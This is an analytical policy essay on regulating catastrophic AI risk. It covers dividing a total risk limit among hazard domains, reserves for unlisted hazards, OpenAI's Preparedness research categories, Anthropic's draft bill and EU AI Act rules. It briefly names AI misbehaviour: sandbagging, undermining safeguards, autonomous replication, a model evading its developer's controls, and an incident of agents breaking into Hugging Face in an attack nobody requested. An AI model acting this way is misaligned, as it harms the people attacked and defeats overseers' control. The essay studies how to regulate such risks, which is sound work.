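With equal shares, each risk is 2 and the cost is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, or $500 million. This method is simple, and the regulator doesn't need to know the costs or current risks. The British regulators used it for aircraft. Its main weakness is that the result depends on the number of categories.

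The regulator can also divide the total in proportion to current risk. Suppose the developer's cyber risk is 2 and its chemical risk is 6. To reduce the total from 8 to 4, the regulator halves both, giving shares of 1 and 3. The cost is 9 + 0.33 = 9.33, because the developer must halve a cyber risk that it has already paid to reduce. If the current risks were 6 and 2 instead, the shares would be 3 and 1, and the cost would be 4. This method requires visible progress in every domain, but it gives the largest share to the domain that the developer has neglected most. A developer that expects such a rule may delay its safeguards to get a larger allowance.

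The cheapest division is the one where a further small reduction in risk costs the same in both domains. That marginal cost is 9/r₁² for cyber risk and 1/r₂² for chemical risk. With equal shares, these are 2.25 and 0.25. Allowing slightly more cyber risk would therefore save nine times as much as it would cost to reduce chemical risk by the same amount. The developer can keep saving money by shifting the allowance until the marginal costs are equal:

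> 9/r₁² = 1/r₂², so r₁ = 3r₂, which gives r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1

The cost is then 3 + 1 = 4, or $400 million.

| Illustrative method | Cyber share | Chemical share | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 500 |
| Current risk, if now 2 and 6 | 1 | 3 | 933 |
| Current risk, if now 6 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 400 |
| Equal marginal cost | 3 | 1 | 400 |

To set these shares itself, a regulator has to estimate the costs, but the estimates don't have to be very accurate. If it thought the 9 in the formula was a 4, it would set shares of 2.67 and 1.33, and the true cost would be $413 million. But a regulator that confused the two domains would set shares of 1 and 3 and raise the cost to $933 million. If it doesn't know which risk is more expensive to reduce, equal shares are the safer choice.

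### The efficiency argument

If the regulator leaves the total undivided, it does not have to estimate costs. The developer knows more about its own costs than the regulator does and has a financial reason to find the cheapest division. It can also change the division when a new safeguard becomes available, without waiting for the regulator to revise the shares.

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds partly on the grounds that thresholds help allocate safety resources consistently. If "consistently" means that an extra dollar reduces risk equally in every domain, separate thresholds don't guarantee consistency. With equal shares in the example, the last dollar spent on chemical safeguards removes nine times as much risk as the last dollar spent on cyber safeguards. On this reading, their argument supports one total limit more strongly than it supports risk thresholds in general.

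The public could also benefit from the efficiency. For the same $500 million that equal shares cost, the developer could reduce the total risk from 4 to 3.2 by keeping the shares in a ratio of three to one. But a total limit alone doesn't require this, and the developer may keep the $100 million it saves instead. To secure the reduction, the regulator would have to lower the limit or add a duty to reduce risk further, such as the British ALARP rule.

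Safeguards that work in several domains strengthen the argument. Suppose the developer is already using the cheapest division, and a new monitoring system would cut both risks by 0.04 for $6 million a year. Other measures could achieve the same reduction in either domain alone for about $4 million, so two teams with separate budgets would each reject the system. Together they would spend about $8 million on those measures, $2 million more than the monitoring costs.

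With two domains and costs of this form, though, equal shares never cost more than twice as much as the cheapest division, and they are the cheapest if the domains are equally expensive. Nobody knows the real cost curves for AI safeguards, so the saving from unequal shares could be small. The size of the saving matters because letting a developer trade one risk for another also has disadvantages.

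### Moving risk between groups

Moving from equal shares to the cheapest division saves the developer $100 million and keeps its total risk at 4, but it raises the cyber risk from 2 to 3 and lowers the chemical risk from 2 to 1. Suppose a cyber catastrophe would mostly kill hospital patients and a chemical attack would mostly kill commuters. The patients' risk would rise by half while the commuters' risk halved, and the patients could reasonably ask why they should bear more risk to save the developer money.

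Such a trade is easier to defend when both hazards threaten the same people. The FAA combined the three launch hazards, which mostly threaten people near the launch site. It separated launch from reentry partly because they generally endanger different populations. SpaceX's flight back to Cape Canaveral was a harder case because it brought the rocket stage down near people instead of in the ocean. The populations threatened by different AI hazards overlap only in part, since a pandemic could reach almost anyone while a gas attack would kill people in one place.

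Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, which is about overall harm and benefit, but they add that regulators can design thresholds to reflect other principles, such as fairness. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter risk thresholds for particularly vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

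This objection supports protecting groups directly more than it supports separate domain limits. A cyber limit covers attacks on both banks and hospitals, so a developer could stay within it while the risk shifted from bank customers to patients. Adding a limit on each individual's risk to the total limit would protect the patients whichever hazard threatened them, as the FAA's individual limits do for people near a launch.

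### Rewarding low estimates

A total limit also gives the developer a reason to underestimate risk wherever the evidence is weakest. Suppose the second hazard is loss of control instead of a chemical attack, with the same costs. The true risks are 3 for cyber and 1 for loss of control. The developer lowers its estimate for loss of control to 0.2 by choosing optimistic assumptions that nobody can disprove. It can then let its cyber risk rise to 3.8, which saves $63 million a year. Its reported total stays at 4, but the true total rises to 4.8.

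Separate limits of 3 and 1 would prevent this transfer by confining the effect of a bad estimate to one hazard, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to underestimate. If the developer kept underestimating loss of control by a factor of five, it could weaken its safeguards against that hazard until its estimate reached 1, when the true risk would be 5. It would save $80 million a year, and the true total would be 8.

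Under a total limit, even an honest developer would have a reason to make less cautious assumptions. With separate limits, a cautious assumption about loss of control doesn't constrain the developer as long as the estimate stays within that hazard's limit, but under a total it leaves less room for cyber risk. The Federal Register notice makes a similar point about rockets: applicants would do well to use realistic assumptions because these produce lower totals than conservative ones.

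The launch rules also suggest some protections. The Air Force, not SpaceX, calculated the risk for the Falcon 9 launch. And for a new rocket with two flights and no failures, the FAA's standard method gives a failure probability of 0.28, far above the observed failure rate of zero. An AI regulator could likewise set a high default risk estimate for any domain with little evidence, which a developer could lower only by producing better evidence. The developer would then gain more from research than from optimistic assumptions.

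A regulator could also give a developer only partial credit for reducing risk in a poorly understood domain when the developer uses that reduction to justify more risk elsewhere. With half credit, a claimed reduction of 0.8 in loss-of-control risk would let cyber risk rise by only 0.4, and the true total would be 4.4 instead of 4.8. When estimates for a domain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, no reasonable discount would be enough, and the regulator should forbid such trades.

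## Hazards that are not on the list

A regulator can forbid trades only between hazards that it has named. Suppose it limits biological, chemical, cyber and autonomy risk to 0.0002 a year each, and a developer is exactly at all four limits. If the developer's models also created a yearly risk of 0.001 by a fifth route, such as feeding false alarms into a nuclear power's early-warning system, the developer would still pass. In effect, a set of domain limits places no limit at all on a hazard that isn't on the list. (AI figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

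The wording of an aggregate limit covers the fifth hazard, because it applies to events of any kind. But the developer shows that it complies by adding up the risks from the pathways its assessors have thought of, so any other pathway counts as zero. The developer would report a total of 0.0008 when the true figure was 0.0018, and readers of the report couldn't tell. Once somebody discovers the hazard, a developer under an aggregate limit of 0.001 is immediately over the limit and has to act, whereas under domain limits the regulator first has to write a fifth limit, and the model may stay in use while it does.

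### The fault-tree experiments

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw a diagram without three of the named branches. Anyone who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

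| Average share of starting failures (%) | Full diagram | First shortened diagram | Second shortened diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | Removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
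| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The first shortened diagram left out branches that the full-diagram group had thought responsible for 39% of failures. "All other problems" rose by only 6.2 percentage points, about a sixth of the missing share. In the second, the missing share was 53.3%, and "All other problems" rose by 14.9 points, a little over a quarter of it. Participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Asking people to consider how complete the diagram was helped only partly, and experienced car mechanics also gave "All other problems" far too little.

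In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) suggested that some participants may have interpreted the remaining branches broadly enough to include the missing causes. A flat battery, for example, can reasonably count as a fault in the starting system. If so, they hadn't forgotten the battery, and the experiment overstates how much they overlooked. Support theory would still predict some neglect, since people give less weight to possibilities they aren't reminded of.

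The experiment differs from an AI risk assessment because its shares had to add up to 100, so omitting a cause made the listed causes look more common. The number of AI catastrophes is not fixed in this way, and omitting a pathway makes the total look smaller. AI assessors also have no full diagram to compare with their own. If they add a line for "other" hazards and fill it in by intuition, the figure will probably be too low.

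### OpenAI's watch list

One response is to keep a second list of hazards that are not yet ready for limits. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for a tracked category, which is one with thresholds and required safeguards. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the model), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet these criteria become research categories. OpenAI named five in April 2025:

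- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological hazards

OpenAI said it was developing threat models and tests for these areas. A watch list therefore gives somebody a reason to study a hazard before it is urgent. But a research category has no threshold, and OpenAI set no deadline for promoting a category or explaining why it hadn't. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on long-range autonomy, which was on this list and so couldn't trigger anything by itself.

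It makes sense to require that a risk be measurable before setting a capability threshold for it, because a company can't act on a test that doesn't exist. But it is perverse to use the same requirement to decide which hazards matter, since a hazard may be hard to measure because researchers understand it poorly, and that should increase concern.

The research categories seem not to have changed since 2025, but OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work on biological and cyber risk among other teams, the Financial Times reported. Specialists may do that work just as well, but a team that studied extreme risks in general was also well placed to take on hazards that no other team covered. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may also change the list. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*,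 the rewrite comes as OpenAI's models approach or cross thresholds in the current framework, much of which dates from 2023.

### Persuasion and "orphan risks"

A developer can also remove a hazard from its list. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it sixteen months later and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its guidelines for how models behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

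Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, uses this case in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, July 2026). He defines an orphan risk as one that matters to society but that no organisation's risk management takes responsibility for. He accepts that OpenAI's other measures against persuasion were real, but they were discretionary, and OpenAI published no thresholds or advance commitments that outsiders could use to judge them.

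OpenAI restored persuasion to its list in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", a somewhat narrower category in its Frontier Governance Framework. Maynard finds little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown. He argues instead that California and the European Union had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

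Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that a risk usually has to pass to stay in a company's framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI explicitly requires risks to be measurable and severe, but the filter for competitive cost has to be inferred, since no company is likely to write that it dropped a hazard because managing it would help competitors. The paper is a preprint, and Maynard rewrote it from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies.

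OpenAI had a defensible reason for the removal, since most manipulation is far below its framework's minimum severity. Maynard would instead redefine risk as a threat to anything people value, which would bring in many harms that are left to other rules under a limit on catastrophic risk. But some manipulation could lead to a catastrophe, such as by provoking a war or persuading people to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic. Those cases belong in a total even if manipulation in general does not, and after April 2025 OpenAI had no tracked category for them.

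### Searching without a list

A developer can look for hazards before they attract attention. Campos and colleagues recommend starting with published catalogues of AI risks and excluding a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer must document the reason for each exclusion. This reverses the burden in OpenAI's criteria, where a risk stays off the tracked list until it qualifies.

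They recommend open-ended red teaming by both staff and outsiders to find risks that no catalogue contains. Their example is long context, a model's ability to take in a great deal of text at once. Developers had worried about dangerous biology that a model learned in training, but a model with a long context can also learn it from documents that a user supplies. A developer that had filtered the training data would therefore have to revise its risk estimate. The hazard domain was already on the list here, and the testers would have found a missing pathway within it.

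Testers can produce far more odd findings than anybody can model in detail, so Campos and colleagues suggest several rounds of triage, analyzing a finding more closely as it proves significant. Early on, a team might use a fishbone diagram, which sorts the possible causes of an event into groups along a central line. Campos and colleagues also want developers to promise not to suppress or interfere with what outside testers find. Without that promise, a company that dislikes a finding could keep it from becoming a listed hazard.

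The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar search. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to meet binding duties under the AI Act. It names the same four risks as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to identify other systemic risks from their models. These companies consider threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also agree that they should take account of trends in research and adoption, so a hazard needn't have caused harm before they consider it.

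A company still decides which other risks are systemic, and each one it identifies gives it more work. An alert regulator could catch risks that companies leave out. But when the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### The launch rule's clause on other hazards

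The FAA's combined risk limit for rockets, 100 in a million, covers only three named hazards. For "any other hazard", the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements* let the head of the FAA judge the public risk case by case.

The clause gives the official authority over hazards that aren't on the list, so an operator can't argue that a new hazard is lawful because the rule didn't mention it. But the clause sets no numerical limit. If the three named hazards came to 90 in a million and a novel fuel added 40 by some other mechanism, the official would have to decide whether 130 was too much.

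That discretion works for rockets partly because other duties bring new hazards to the official's attention. An operator that relies on a flight hazard analysis must document how it will identify new hazards throughout the vehicle's life. The analysis must cover hazards from software, human factors, reused parts and interactions between them. After a flight, the operator must look for anomalies relevant to public safety and deal with them before the next flight. The operator also needs a licence, which the official can refuse.

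The United States does not license AI models, so a clause on other hazards in an AI law would have little effect unless the law also required developers to report what they found and gave the regulator an occasion to decide. Case-by-case judgement also can't help with a hazard that nobody has noticed.

### Numerical reserves

A number can cover hazards that nobody has noticed, at least roughly. NASA engineers use the term "unknown and underappreciated risks" for hazards that a risk model omits or understates. Both Space Shuttle disasters involved underappreciated risks. Engineers knew before the Challenger disaster in 1986 that hot gas was damaging the seals on the boosters, and before the loss of Columbia in 2003 that foam was striking the vehicle, but NASA had underestimated both hazards.

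*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. The chance of losing the crew and vehicle fell from roughly one in ten per flight in the early years to about one in 90 by the end of the programme. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main causes of the risk. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, had found that estimates at NASA ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and that managers gave the lowest. Even the estimate of one in 100 was about ten times too low for the early flights.

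*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett (2016), draws on the records of spacecraft, nuclear reactors and aircraft. For a new system, the risk missing from the model can be as large as the modelled risk, or larger. The paper's remedy is to keep the modelled risk well below the limit. If the missing and modelled risks are equal and the limit is one in 100, the modelled risk has to stay below one in 200. If the missing risk is four times as large, the modelled risk has to stay below one in 500.

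Toby Ord estimates unforeseen risks separately in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. That includes one in ten from AI that doesn't share human values, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 30 from "unforeseen" risks that humans create. Unforeseen risks therefore make up a fifth of the total. Ord says that his figures are rough and could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but leaving out the unforeseen risks because their estimate is a guess would in effect set it to zero. His figures also concern every human activity and a much higher severity threshold than most AI limits would use.

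### How a residual allowance works

A regulator can combine these ideas in a residual allowance. Suppose the total limit is 0.001 a year, and the regulator gives each of the four domains 0.0002 and keeps the remaining 0.0002 in reserve. Researchers then discover a fifth hazard with an estimated risk of 0.00015. The reserve covers it, so the developer is still within the total limit and needn't withdraw its models at once. But only 0.00005 remains, so a second new hazard of the same size would raise the total risk to 0.0011, which is over the limit.

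The regulator therefore has to reset the shares. One way is to restore the full reserve and divide the rest equally among five domains:

| Illustrative yearly risk, per 100,000 | At first | After the discovery | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four original domains | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| New hazard | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Reserve | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each original domain loses a fifth of its allowance, even though nothing in those domains has changed. Biosecurity staff may resent losing part of theirs because of somebody else's discovery. The regulator could instead raise the total, but it would then again be a sum that nobody chose. It could also leave the reserve at 5 and hope that the next hazard is small. A third option is to give the new hazard a limit of 10 and require the developer to reduce it, which would leave 17.5 for each of the others.

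To prevent arguments, the regulator should decide in advance when a hazard moves onto the list. A reasonable rule is to add a hazard when assessors can trace a credible pathway from a model to an event above the severity floor and estimate the hazard's risk at more than a quarter of the reserve. A near miss should be enough without an estimate, for instance if an attack failed only because the attackers made an elementary mistake. Smaller hazards can stay off the list but should still count against the reserve. Otherwise the regulator could miss that four hazards at 4 in 100,000 each add up to most of the reserve, because none of them reaches the threshold of 5 in 100,000.

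A hazard shouldn't have to be measurable to be added to the list. If experts can't agree on a usable estimate of its risk, the regulator can subtract a default amount from the reserve until they do. A developer that wants to drop a hazard, as OpenAI dropped persuasion, should have to show either that the hazard has no credible pathway to harm at or above the severity floor or that its remaining risk is now counted in another domain.

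### How large the reserve should be

Past incidents offer one way to estimate how much a list is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

> chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

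Suppose a database contains 40 AI incidents, and three types of incident have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. This is because if you remove each incident in turn and compare it with the other 39, three of the 40 will have no match, so each of those three would have been a new type.

The estimate depends on how analysts define a type. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face could be classified as another computer intrusion, or as the first case of hundreds of agents organising an attack that nobody had requested. If a finer classification of the same 40 incidents produced eight one-off types, the estimate would rise to 20%. Chance also affects the estimate because there are so few one-offs. One fewer would have lowered the original estimate to 5%.

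A more serious problem is that incidents may not predict catastrophes. Most incidents are small, and the formula estimates the share of incidents that will be new, not the share of deaths or the chance of an event above the severity floor. It also assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, but new models can do things that old ones couldn't, and attackers look for methods that defenders haven't seen.

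Safeguards also skew the mixture toward new types of catastrophe, because developers design them for known hazards. Suppose 7.5% of potential catastrophes are of new types, and safeguards stop 90% of those of known types but none of the others. Of every 1,000 potential catastrophes, about 93 of known types and 75 of new types would still happen. New types would then account for 45% of the catastrophes that happen, six times the share estimated from the incident data.

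For a total limit of 0.001, the Good–Turing figure gives a reserve of 0.000075, Ord's proportion gives 0.0002, and NASA's experience with new systems suggests at least 0.0005. These methods estimate different things, so their average would mean little. The lowest figure is the hardest to defend for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A regulator could start with a large reserve and reduce it if several years of serious searching revealed few new hazards, much as NASA's margin is meant to matter most for a new vehicle.

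### Whether anybody can verify it

One objection to the reserve is that nobody can measure a risk that nobody has described. A developer could declare that its unknown risks were within the reserve, and no inspector could prove otherwise. On this view, the reserve only makes the total look complete, and the regulator would do better to admit that the limit covers only listed hazards.

An inspector can, however, check the part of the rule that constrains the developer. With a reserve of 0.0002, the listed risks may total no more than 0.0008, and anyone with the estimates can add them up. The reserve is a safety margin, like the extra strength an engineer gives a bridge without having to show which unexpected load it will carry.

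Experience can also show that a reserve was too small. If newly discovered hazards had added 0.0003 a year in each of the past three years, a reserve of 0.0002 would be hard to justify. But few discoveries would not show that a reserve was too large, because they may only mean that nobody searched.

A reserve can even discourage developers from searching for unlisted hazards, since finding one leaves less of the limit for the others. To counter this, the regulator could set the default reserve at 0.0004 and lower it to 0.0002 for developers that give independent testers enough time and access. Inspectors can verify access and hours of testing, even though they can't verify the unknown risk. A developer that refused to search would have only 0.0006 for its listed hazards.

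These replies don't entirely answer the objection. A developer that keeps its listed risks below 0.0008 has shown that it left a margin for unlisted hazards, but it hasn't shown that the margin is large enough. A regulator should explain this when it reports compliance, and should not tell the public that total risk is below 0.001.

### A closed list in a draft law

The choice of which hazards to list matters more when the list determines what a government may do in an emergency. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would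 also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Outside evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

The bill's three threats don't include chemical or nuclear weapons, though Anthropic's own policy has thresholds for chemical weapons. Suppose evaluators found that a model was about to help a group release nerve gas in a city, and that the group needed no cyberattack and the model was obeying its user. Under the bill as the press has described it, the department couldn't seek an order, however many people were in danger. Semafor reported in September that Senator Ted Cruz had described the Senate legislation he is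 working on as covering "biological or nuclear threats", so each list omits something the other includes.

A company spokesperson confirmed in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the bill grew out of the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework lists four risks, and the fourth is automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic chose these risks because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects that the list may need to change.

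The draft makes such a change difficult. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. He credits the draft for its provisions on automated research, but automated research isn't one of the threats for which the government could block a model.

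A serious argument for a closed list is that the power to stop a company's main product is easy to abuse. A vague phrase such as "any serious danger" would let officials use that power against a company they disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered it to restrict foreign access to two of its models, though it later lifted the order. With a short list, a judge also knows what the government has to prove.

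But the bill has other protections against abuse. The risk must be imminent and exceed a minimum severity, and the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. Given those conditions, the list mainly excludes cases in which the government could prove to a court that many people were about to die from a hazard not on it.

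Anthropic has since promised changes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The specific revision that Anthropic's head of federal affairs announced was to the language on state laws, not the three threats. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as covering all three threats, and called it an early, private document and one of several competing proposals.

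The company's other statements are broader. In an October 15 letter to California's governor, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that "poses a serious risk". On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five rules for Congress to adopt. One would allow the government to block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That rule could cover more than the October draft, depending on which capabilities have limits.

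Congress could keep the short list and add a clause like the one in the launch rule. The department would follow the draft's procedure for the three named threats, but would have to meet a higher standard of proof for any other hazard. An order covering an unlisted hazard would expire after perhaps 30 days unless the judge renewed it. An official who wanted to misuse the clause would still have to convince a judge that more than 50 lives or $1 billion were at immediate risk.

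## Using domain limits and a total together

A regulator can set a limit for each hazard domain and a total above them, and European Union law already has two rules of this kind. Article 9(5) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Measure 4.1 of the EU's code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Under both, a company has to judge each risk separately and also judge the overall risk, but neither rule explains how to get from the separate judgements to the overall one. (AI figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

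### Two judgements in EU law

The AI Act requires providers to reduce risk until they can judge that both the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk" are acceptable, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of July 2026.

The Commission's original proposal had both parts too, but it referred to "any" residual risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and recommended letting providers weigh costs, benefits and what was reasonable. The final text refers to "relevant" risk, and the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but it still doesn't define "acceptable". Nobody has had to comply with the article yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the main duties for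 high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Measure 4.1 applies to frontier models directly, and companies that have signed the code must already follow it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, make the same double demand as Article 9(5). For each main risk, a company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify that approach. (Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.)

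The code provides no method for the overall judgement. It requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. But it lets companies express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which cannot be added up to give a total risk.

The wording also leaves a possible loophole. Companies apply their criteria to each risk to determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A company could take this to mean that the overall risk is acceptable whenever every separate risk is, which would make the word "overall" redundant.

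There are good arguments against that reading. The code recognises that one systemic risk can trigger others, and signatories agree to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses the legal principle of *effet utile*, under which a provision should have a practical effect. The paper interprets a different part of the code, but on the same principle, the overall judgement should add something to the separate ones.

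Even so, the judgement covers one model at a time, including all its versions, so a company never has to add up the risk from all its models.

### How companies and the AI Office have applied it

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Daws (July 2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work fitted the code. But OpenAI's framework for complying with the code has no published rule for combining risks.

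The template framework that METR (2025) published for companies to copy doesn't provide a method either. It says that the company will analyse each risk, "and overall systemic risk", to determine whether it is acceptable. The November version includes a warning that METR doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another about copyright and training data. It doesn't list the overall judgement as a subject, though questions about safety could have covered it. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار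 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and that the requests didn't in themselves mean any company had broken the rules.

At a July meeting with signatories, the AI Office said that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. It also said that data on how people use a released model can be used in the risk assessment. Both should make it harder for risk to rise unnoticed from one release to the next, but neither provides a way to calculate total risk.

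So far, the AI Office seems to have left the method to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the office is enforcing rules using criteria that companies partly define themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the companies' choices visible without dictating them. A company might have to disclose whether it reached its overall judgement by adding up probabilities, checking that every domain passed, or relying on an executive's opinion.

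### The combined test

A regulator could give the overall judgement a definite method by combining domain limits, a total and a residual allowance:

1. Each team estimates the yearly probability of an event above the severity floor in its domain, including every pathway that involves the domain.
2. The developer compares each estimate with the domain's limit.
3. One assessor compares the teams' lists of pathways and assigns each shared pathway to a single domain. If the assessor finds a pathway that no team counted, the developer adds it to a domain and repeats step 2.
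4. The developer adds up the domain risks and the residual allowance.
5. The developer compares the result with the total limit.

The developer passes only if it meets every domain limit and the total limit. It has to check the domain limits before assigning shared pathways, because otherwise it could bring a domain under its limit just by reassigning a pathway to another domain.

Suppose the total limit is 0.001 a year, each of the four domains has a limit of 0.0004, and the residual allowance is 0.0001. The domain limits add up to 0.0016, well above the total, because they are meant to stop any one domain from using most of the total, not to divide it into shares.

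| Illustrative yearly risk | Domain limit | Team's estimate | After assigning shared pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.0004 | 0.00035 | 0.00035 |
| Chemical | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Cyber | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Autonomy | 0.0004 | 0.00035 | 0.0002 |
| Residual allowance | | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total (limit 0.001) | | 0.00105 | 0.0009 |

All four domains are within their limits, but their sum plus the residual allowance is 0.00105, which exceeds the total limit, so the developer fails. The developer then documents that the biological and autonomy teams had both included the same 0.00015 chance that a model outside human control helps to create a pathogen. The assessor counts this pathway only in the biological domain, which lowers the total to 0.0009, and the developer passes.

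The verdict therefore depends entirely on the overlap claim, since the models and safeguards are the same in both columns. The claim doesn't have to be exactly right, because an overlap of 0.00005, a third of what the developer claimed, would bring the total down to the limit. But if only the biological team had counted the pathway, the developer has subtracted a real risk, and its true total, including the allowance, is still 0.00105.

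A regulator should therefore allow a deduction only if the developer provides evidence for it. The developer could show that both teams had listed the pathway, with a probability, before anyone calculated the total. If the two probabilities differed, the developer should deduct the lower one.

Outside evaluators could check the claim. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence they should have. At least one evaluator would need to see both teams' work, but a company can prevent this by giving each reviewer a different section. The same evaluator should also look for pathways that both teams left out, because a developer has far more reason to find overlaps than gaps. In this example, a gap of more than 0.0001 would turn the pass back into a failure.

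### From a total to capability thresholds

A total limit will have little effect on release decisions until somebody translates it into capability thresholds. For a single risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues propose that analysts find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the developer added safeguards.

Campos and colleagues include the safeguards explicitly. Their key risk indicators are measurable stand-ins for risk, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. Their key control indicators measure how well safeguards work, for example by counting how many conversations get past them each month. The risk tolerance and the level of capability together set the minimum level of protection, and fixing any two of these three determines the third.

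In a simple version of this relation, safeguards stop a fixed share of attempts:

> remaining risk = risk without safeguards × share of attempts that safeguards miss

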